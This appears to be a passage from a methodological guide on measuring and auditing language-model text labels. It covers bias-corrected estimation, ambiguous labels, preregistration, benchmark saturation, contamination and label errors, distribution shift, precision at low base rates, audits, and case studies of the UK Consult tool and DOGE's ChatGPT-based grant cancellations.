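Card was surprised that DSL did worse than human labels alone, since in theory it should usually do better. He also quotes a second study, by Eddie Yang and others, which found that DSL needs about 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helps. Part of that finding may come from an unfair comparison. Yang and others criticize DSL for having larger standard errors than uncorrected labels, but uncorrected labels look precise only because their standard errors leave out the bias. Sample size probably matters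 too. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) tested DSL and PPI with the numbers of expert labels that applied researchers can afford, and neither theory nor large-sample guarantees settled which was better. One method may have less bias and the other less random error.

The choice of method should depend on the consequences of a wrong answer. Someone who wants to publish a difference, or withdraw a product because of it, needs protection from false positives and should use human labels alone or a corrected estimate. Someone deciding which of 50 products to look into first can rank them by uncorrected labels, as long as a person then reads a sample of messages about the top-ranked products.

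### Texts with no single right label

PPI and DSL assume that every text has one correct label, which people can supply, but many texts don't have one. The message about the tram and the ticket machine could be a complaint or not, depending on how strictly a labeller reads the rule. Nakamura and colleagues, whose three labellers often disagreed even with shared written rules, propose reporting a range instead of forcing a label on such texts.

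For a simple share, counting every ambiguous text as "no" gives the lower end of the range, and counting every one as "yes" gives the upper end, so the range is as wide as the share of ambiguous texts. If 7% of messages are clear complaints and 12% are ambiguous, the true share of complaints lies between 7% and 19%.

Reading 100,000 messages to find the ambiguous ones is impractical, so the researchers treat disagreement among several models as a sign of ambiguity and correct the result in the same way as PPI. Suppose this marks 15% of all messages as ambiguous. In a random sample of 400, it marks 16%, while people judge 12% to be ambiguous. The models' share is 4 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected share for all messages is 15 − 4 = 11%. People who are unsure should count a text as ambiguous, because missing ambiguous texts would make the range too narrow.

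The researchers tried this on a published study of which countries treat climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. The original study argued that the permanent members of the Security Council do so to bring the matter under the Council's control, while small island states have reason to resist. Seven open-weight models labelled 4,525 passages, and the researchers read a random 200 of them and judged 24 to be ambiguous. One ambiguous passage called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention the Security Council, and the definition seemed to require both a threat and a mention of the Council.

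You get the lowest possible difference between two groups by labelling the ambiguous texts "no" in the first group and "yes" in the second, and the highest by doing the reverse. In the climate study, both the uncorrected regression and DSL gave fairly precise estimates. The ranges between the lowest and highest possible estimates were much wider, and some defensible ways of labelling the ambiguous passages reversed the sign of an estimated effect.

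These extremes require a strict reading of the rule for one group and a lenient one for the other, whereas a consistent reader would apply the same reading to every country. If the two or three plausible readings of a rule are known, labelling the texts under each and reporting all the results would give a narrower and more realistic range. Another method draws one of the human labels at random for each disputed text, repeats the analysis many times and pools the results. Nakamura and colleagues object that this averages over different meanings of the category, so the result depends on how many labellers happened to prefer each one.

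The researchers recommend the range only for the ambiguity that remains after the rules have been improved. Labelling all unclear texts "no" would raise agreement, but the count would then measure something narrower than intended.

### Fixing the set-up in advance

Besides checking the model's errors against a labelled sample, researchers can write a plan in advance to guard against their own choices. Labels are now so quick and cheap to produce that a researcher can try twenty prompts in a day and keep the one that gives the difference they hoped for, perhaps without noticing. Camuffo and colleagues compare this to p-hacking and propose their own protocol as a standard to adopt before the problem spreads.

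The plan should name the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the program that reads the answers, the comparison and the statistical test. Researchers often register such a plan publicly, which is called preregistration, and a company can save a dated file. The prompt has to be developed before the plan is final, and it is safest to choose the one whose labels best match human labels on practice texts, without looking at the comparison. If someone changes the prompt after seeing the result, the report should disclose the change and give the results for both versions.

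Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every combination of model and prompt tried, with its result. They found that deliberate manipulation becomes harder if a conclusion must hold across several set-ups fixed in advance. They also suggest running all reasonable set-ups and showing the full range of results. Card doubts that anyone can list every reasonable prompt, and running them all may be very expensive. A workable compromise is to name one main set-up and two or three alternatives from different model families. If the results conflict, it is better to label more texts by hand than to choose one result.

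The plan depends on the model it names staying available. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that an older hosted model may be hard to recover even when its version and prompt were recorded. This matters most for counts over time. If a company labels January's messages with one version and June's with another, a change in the false-alarm rate will look like a change in the customers. With an open-weight model, the company can use the same copy for both months. With a hosted one, it should save the original texts and relabel January's messages whenever the version changes.

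## From a benchmark score to dependable use

Qwen3.8-27B sorted IMDB's film reviews into positive and negative with 96.5% accuracy. A company can expect similar accuracy on its customers' messages only if five conditions hold, any of which can fail in practice: the test was hard enough to tell good models from poor ones, the model had not seen the answers in training, the test's labels were right, the messages resemble the reviews, and complaints are about as common among the messages as negative reviews were in the test.

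### Tests that almost every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when so many models do well on it that it no longer separates them. Ganesh and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when more than half of the models score above 80%. SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant with only seven intents, easily meets that definition, because 32 of their 41 open models passed 80%. On six of the other seven datasets, no model did. One of the 32, BLOOM-7B, reached 91.4% on SNIPS but averaged only 20.8% over all the datasets. SNIPS counts for an eighteenth of that average, and without it BLOOM would average about 17%, so someone who tested BLOOM only on SNIPS would have chosen a model that gets about five in six other requests wrong.

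Two-label film reviews have also nearly stopped separating models. Gemma-4-E4B was 0.9 points behind Qwen on IMDB but 20.5 points behind on the 150 intents of CLINC150. A simple way to check whether a test still separates models is to include a model you know is weak. If it scores almost as well as the others, the test is too easy to help you choose between them.

### Answers the model may have seen

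Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or their answers. Deußer and colleagues found a likely case when they gave Jev the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. They expected low scores in subjects such as mathematics and physics, because TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses and Jev answers in one step without writing out a calculation. Instead, Jev did better on those subjects than on the rest. The two open models in the study did worse on them, and all three models did worse on the calculation-heavy subjects of C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese.

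| Model | MMLU, calculation | MMLU, other | C-Eval, calculation | C-Eval, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 94.3% | 91.3% | 81.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 74.4% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 54.6% | 69.8% | 46.2% | 56.6% |

Language is a poor explanation. Between MMLU and C-Eval, Jev's accuracy fell by 13 points on calculation and 6 points on the other subjects. Gemma's fell by 8 points on calculation and 13 on the other subjects, and Qwen's barely changed on either.

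The researchers then ran two more tests on MMLU's calculation-heavy questions. First, they moved every answer option to a different letter, which would hurt a model that had memorized "the answer is C". Jev still got 94.3% right. They also removed the question and showed only the subject and the four options, to see whether Jev could recognize the right option without it. Its accuracy dropped to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On C-Eval without the questions, it scored 37.3%.

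Memorized answer letters or memorized sets of options can't explain these results. But the results could come from a model that had memorized each question with its answer, or from one that can solve such problems in one step. Changing the numbers in the questions would separate these two explanations, but the researchers left that for later work. They consider exposure to MMLU in training the most plausible explanation and advise caution about other long-established English benchmarks.

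That advice applies to the old sentiment datasets. The IMDB dataset's labels come from reviewers' star ratings, which were public on the IMDB website next to the reviews, so a model could have learned both the text and the labels without seeing the dataset. Sharma and colleagues describe SST, Banking77, CLINC150 and AG News as widely represented in training data. Outsiders can't check whether any of this text was used to train Jev or Qwen, because their training data are not public.

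Researchers can check whether test texts appeared in the training data of OLMo, a family of open models whose training data is published. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, searched OLMo's main training corpus for the test texts of three hate-speech datasets and found between a third and three fifths of them. A text can be in the corpus without its label, so this doesn't prove that the model memorized any answers. The researchers therefore also tested OLMo on a fourth dataset, ToxiGen, after removing the texts that matched the corpus. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo reached 0.870 on the cleaned ToxiGen and averaged 0.873 on the three older sets. Contamination may have had little effect on the older scores, although ToxiGen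 could be an easier test.

A company can avoid the question by testing on its own recent messages, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

### Wrong labels in public tests

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller audited the test sets of ten widely used datasets. A program picked out labels that looked wrong, and crowd workers checked them. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and about 2.9% in IMDB. At that rate, a classifier that read every IMDB review correctly would score about 97%. Qwen's 96.5% is close to that ceiling, and some of the answers marked wrong are probably correct. A score of 99% would be reason to suspect that a model had learned the dataset's mistakes.

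Recent work on hate speech shows larger problems, which come more from the labelling rules than from slips. HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, has no exact definition of hate speech, so *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) borrowed one from an older dataset whose three labels HateXplain had adopted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then flagged 94% of the posts labelled as hate, but only 49% of the posts it flagged had that label. Shubeli and colleagues saw the same pattern with a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. Even among the answers it was surest of, 35.2% differed from the human labels on HateXplain, nearly always because the model called a text hateful and people had not. On another dataset the figure was 7.3%. Either both models are too strict or HateXplain's labellers were lenient, and we can't tell which from the scores.

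The split between training and test texts can also be faulty. In the official version of HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants, tweets with certain hashtags are labeled "hate" at different rates in the two parts, so a classifier is marked down for applying what it learned about them. In another set, Dynamic, the two parts are too similar. Many of its texts are existing ones with a small change that reverses the label, and the official split put versions of the same text on both sides. Paschalides and colleagues had to remove 14.7% of the training texts to keep classifiers from training on near copies of test texts.

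### Another source, period or language

Classifiers trained on one source often fail on another, even when the task has the same name. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT on each of three hate-speech datasets. Each version scored a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on new texts from its own dataset. The version trained on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter scored only 0.429 on the Dynamic dataset and 0.273 on HateCheck, a collection of short test cases. That is worse than the 0.407 it would have scored on HateCheck by calling every text hateful. The datasets differ in their definitions, sources and labellers, so the researchers can't say how much each contributed to the drop.

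Models that work from instructions avoid some of this, but their rankings still change from one dataset to the next. Decider, the open typed-decision model, scored highest of the ten such models on the YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments, with 0.801 to GPT-6 Sol's 0.682. On Dynamic, Decider came eighth with 0.586 and GPT-6 Sol came first with 0.897. Adding each dataset's own definition of hate speech to the prompt didn't reliably help. It changed up to 28% of a model's labels, but agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons and worsened significantly in another 8. A platform that changes its policy therefore has to test the model again after changing the prompt.

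In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to test classifiers that detect malicious instructions to chatbots. In the usual test, on new texts from the same datasets used in training, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on that one. Across four underlying language models, the usual test overstated the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

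The likely reason is that many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well just by recognizing where a text came from. Similarly, if a company's complaints mostly arrive through a web form and its praise comes from a survey, a classifier might learn the form's standard wording instead of what a complaint is. The company can check for this by leaving out one channel or product at a time in the same way.

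The language of the text can matter even more. On Belebele, a reading test with four answer options, Jev got 97.2% in English and a median of 91.1% over 122 language varieties, but it scored below 70% in ten of them and only 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would get 33%, it got 90.5% in English, 82.7% in French and between 33.8% and 70.3% in 16 African languages. Scores in a language tend to be correlated across tasks, so a low published score on one task is a useful warning about others.

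Performance does not always drop on texts from a later period. Consult, a UK government tool, sorts replies to public consultations by theme. *Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) reports an average F1 of 0.816 on replies received while a consultation was open and 0.849 on a sample checked after it had closed. This test covered one subject over a short time, and a product launch or a scandal could change messages much more.

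A classifier that fails on a new source doesn't always need a full new training set. Shubeli and colleagues had Llama 3 label texts from the new dataset, kept the labels with at least 85% confidence, and fine-tuned a BERT classifier on them. This raised the average AUC from 0.672 to 0.861 without any new human labels. When BERT trained on its own confident labels instead, the average fell to 0.647. Adding human labels for 200 randomly chosen texts to Llama's labels gave 0.865, while 200 human labels alone gave 0.765. With 2,000 human labels, adding Llama's raised the average only from 0.891 to 0.899. So a language model's labels help most when people have labelled a few hundred texts or fewer.

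### When complaints become rarer

The complaints model from the 400-message example shows how far precision can fall as a category gets rarer. It catches 75% of complaints and wrongly flags 5.6% of ordinary messages. For 10,000 messages, this gives:

| Share of complaints | Complaints caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,750 | 278 | 93% | 84.7% |
| 10% | 750 | 500 | 60% | 92.5% |
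| 2% | 150 | 544 | 22% | 94.1% |
| 0.5% | 38 | 553 | 6% | 94.3% |

If complaints fall from 10% to 2% of messages, precision falls from 60% to 22% while accuracy rises. Staff who used to find real complaints in three of every five flagged messages now find them in about one in five, and they may start to skim. Raising the cut-off would restore some precision but lower recall. Many public test sets, including IMDB, are half positive and half negative, so precision measured on them will be far higher than it would be for a rare category.

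The calculation assumes that the remaining complaints are as easy to recognize as the earlier ones. If complaints fell because the company fixed its most obvious fault, those left may be harder to spot, which would lower recall too.

The share of messages that the model flags is easy to monitor. Here it falls from 12.5% to 6.9%. A change like this can come from the customers or from the model, so it is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how much either has changed.

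### A trial beside the existing process

The best test of a classifier is a trial in which it labels incoming messages while the staff work as before. Nobody acts on the model's labels, and the staff don't see them, because people who see a suggested label tend to accept it. The trial should last long enough to include regular variations in the work, such as the messages that follow monthly bills.

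The staff's labels contain mistakes too, so they can't serve as the reference. People who see neither the staff's labels nor the model's need to label a random sample of the messages, using the same method as for the test set. The company can then score both the model and the existing process against those labels. If the model's recall is 75%, it would be an improvement on staff who catch 60% of complaints, but not on staff who catch 95%.

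Before the trial, the company should write down what result would be good enough. For example, it might require that the lower end of the 95% interval for recall is above 70%, that precision is at least 50%, and that no product has clearly lower recall than the others. Without a rule set in advance, it is too easy to find a reason to accept any result, especially after months of work.

The rule also determines how large the sample must be. If the model's true recall is 80%, it would meet the recall requirement only about half the time on a sample with 80 complaints. Passing four times in five takes about 150 complaints, which means labelling 1,500 messages if one in ten is a complaint. A company that can't label that many should openly set a lower bar rather than ignore the interval.

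### Changes to the model

The version that goes into use should be the one that passed the trial, with the same prompt, software and cut-off. A new version needs a new test, even if its general scores are better. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies how changing a language model affects small detectors that read its internal states. It counts a detector's fixed cut-off as failed if the share of harmless texts flagged at least doubles or falls to half or less. This rule is sensible for other classifiers too, because doubling the false alarms would overwhelm the staff, and halving them may mean that the classifier also misses more real cases. The AUC can stay the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

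Regularly rerunning a fixed set of texts shows whether the model itself has changed. Sharma and colleagues ran the same 200 texts at the start of every session with Jev, compared the results with the last accepted run, and never combined results from before and after an alarm. If an update changes 1% of labels, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 labels will change. Comparing probabilities as well as labels reveals smaller changes, and including borderline texts makes the set more sensitive.

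The company should run the set on a schedule and after any change to the model, prompt, list of labels, software or customer contact form. If the model's answers on the set stay the same but it flags a different share of incoming messages, the messages have probably changed.

### Auditing the messages that the model did not flag

Staff who handle the flagged messages learn the model's precision as they work, but someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged messages to estimate how many complaints it missed.

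Estimating recall this way takes months when complaints are rare. At a 2% rate, the company gets 200 complaints among 10,000 messages a month. The model catches 150, and the 50 it misses are among about 9,300 unflagged messages. A random sample of 400 of these would contain about two complaints. Finding two would suggest about 47 missed complaints, but the 95% interval runs from 13 to 168, so the model's recall could be anywhere from 47% to 92%. After six months of such samples, with 12 complaints found in 2,400 messages, the interval for recall narrows to between 65% and 85%.

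Oversampling messages just below the cut-off, then weighting the results to correct for it, makes the audit more efficient, as long as even messages the model scores as almost certainly harmless have some chance of being selected.

### Checking the audits continually

A company with a running audit will look at the results every week, but the 5% risk of error in an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a single look, at a sample size fixed in advance. If a team looks after each of 50 equal batches and raises the alarm the first time the interval excludes the agreed error rate, it has about a one-in-three chance of raising a false alarm at some point.

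A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every audited text, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. The team can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop whenever it has seen enough. Each interval is somewhat wider than an ordinary confidence interval computed from the same texts.

One way to build such a guarantee is to bet against a claim. Suppose the company has agreed to accept an error rate of 5% but worries that the real rate is 10%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time the audit finds a wrong label, the stake doubles (0.10 / 0.05 = 2). Each time it finds a right one, the stake shrinks by about 5% (0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947). The company raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the real error rate is 5%, the game is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, and the chance that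 the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the real rate is 10%, the stake takes roughly 150 audited texts on average to reach 20. To turn this into a confidence sequence, a program makes such bets against every possible error rate and keeps the rates it has not yet ruled out.

The alarm stays valid if the error rate varies, as long as the rate never exceeds 5%. But a long period with few errors shrinks the stake to almost nothing, so the alarm reacts slowly when the error rate rises. Restarting the stake every quarter solves this, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

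Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine this kind of betting with a model's labels. Their program sends each new text to a person with a probability that is higher when the human label is harder to predict. It weights the human labels to account for these probabilities and, like prediction-powered inference, also uses the model's labels for the texts that nobody reads.

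On a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate people's average preference with an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The guarantee assumes that the texts arrive independently from a source that doesn't change, so a company should start a new sequence after a product launch or any other known change.

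### A tool with an official evaluation

The Incubator for AI, which builds software for the UK government, developed Consult to analyse replies to public consultations. The tool proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and language models then assign one or more themes to each reply. The Department for Work and Pensions had Consult evaluated on a consultation about disability benefits before deciding whether to use it on all the replies.

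Reviewers checked 87,738 replies, 17,000 of them twice. They left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of the replies checked once, with an average F1 of 0.816. Where two reviewers checked the same reply, they chose identical themes 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. The Incubator for AI concluded that reviewers agreed with the tool more than with each other.

The design makes that result almost inevitable. The reviewers saw Consult's themes first and edited them, and half of the checks took 19 seconds or less. Each reviewer's final list differs from Consult's only by their own edits, while two reviewers' lists differ from each other by both people's edits. If two reviewers each changed 27% of replies at random, both would leave only 53% unchanged, even if Consult had no advantage over a person. The comparison would have been fair if the reviewers had chosen themes without seeing Consult's.

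Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it added wrong ones. The ranking of the common themes, which matters more to policy officials than the exact counts, shifted by only half a place on average. Reviewers changed the themes about equally often for people with and without a disability (27.0% and 27.6%).

Consult's first results on replies organized by a campaign website were worrying, with F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who agreed with each other at only 0.48. In a second round with one reviewer, its F1 was about 0.86. The evaluation calls this encouraging but doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled. The department later described its use of the tool in an annex to the UK government's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation*.

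Consult also sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, with 22 hours of checking by experts. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The comparison favors Consult, because it's easier to match at least one of two groups than to match a particular one. A third group that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time could match at least one of them on up to 77.5% of replies. The F1 scores are a better guide. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

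The UK government said in an earlier press release that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every reply, although they would still review how it sorted the replies. Random audits will then be the main safeguard, and auditors should look especially for missing themes.

### A classifier that decided which grants to end

In April 2025, the US government cancelled over $100 million in grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholars, writers and museums. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body linked to Elon Musk, chose which grants to cancel. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the lead staff admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

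Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* includes the prompt used to label grants with ChatGPT. It asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required a yes or no followed by an explanation, all in under 120 characters. This was a narrow classification task with two labels, but the prompt had no labelling rules, definition of DEI or "unclear" option, and "relate at all" covers almost any project about a minority. One of the grants labelled as DEI was for an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. ChatGPT may have answered the question as asked, but the answer was a poor guide to whether a grant should end.

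The agency had people who could have supplied better labels. Its leadership made its own recommendations about the grants, but DOGE staff overrode them, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. Comparing the two sets of decisions on even 100 random grants before any letters went out would have shown how much they differed and on which kinds of project.

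On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them, so a more accurate classifier would not have made them lawful. She ordered the government to withdraw them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".
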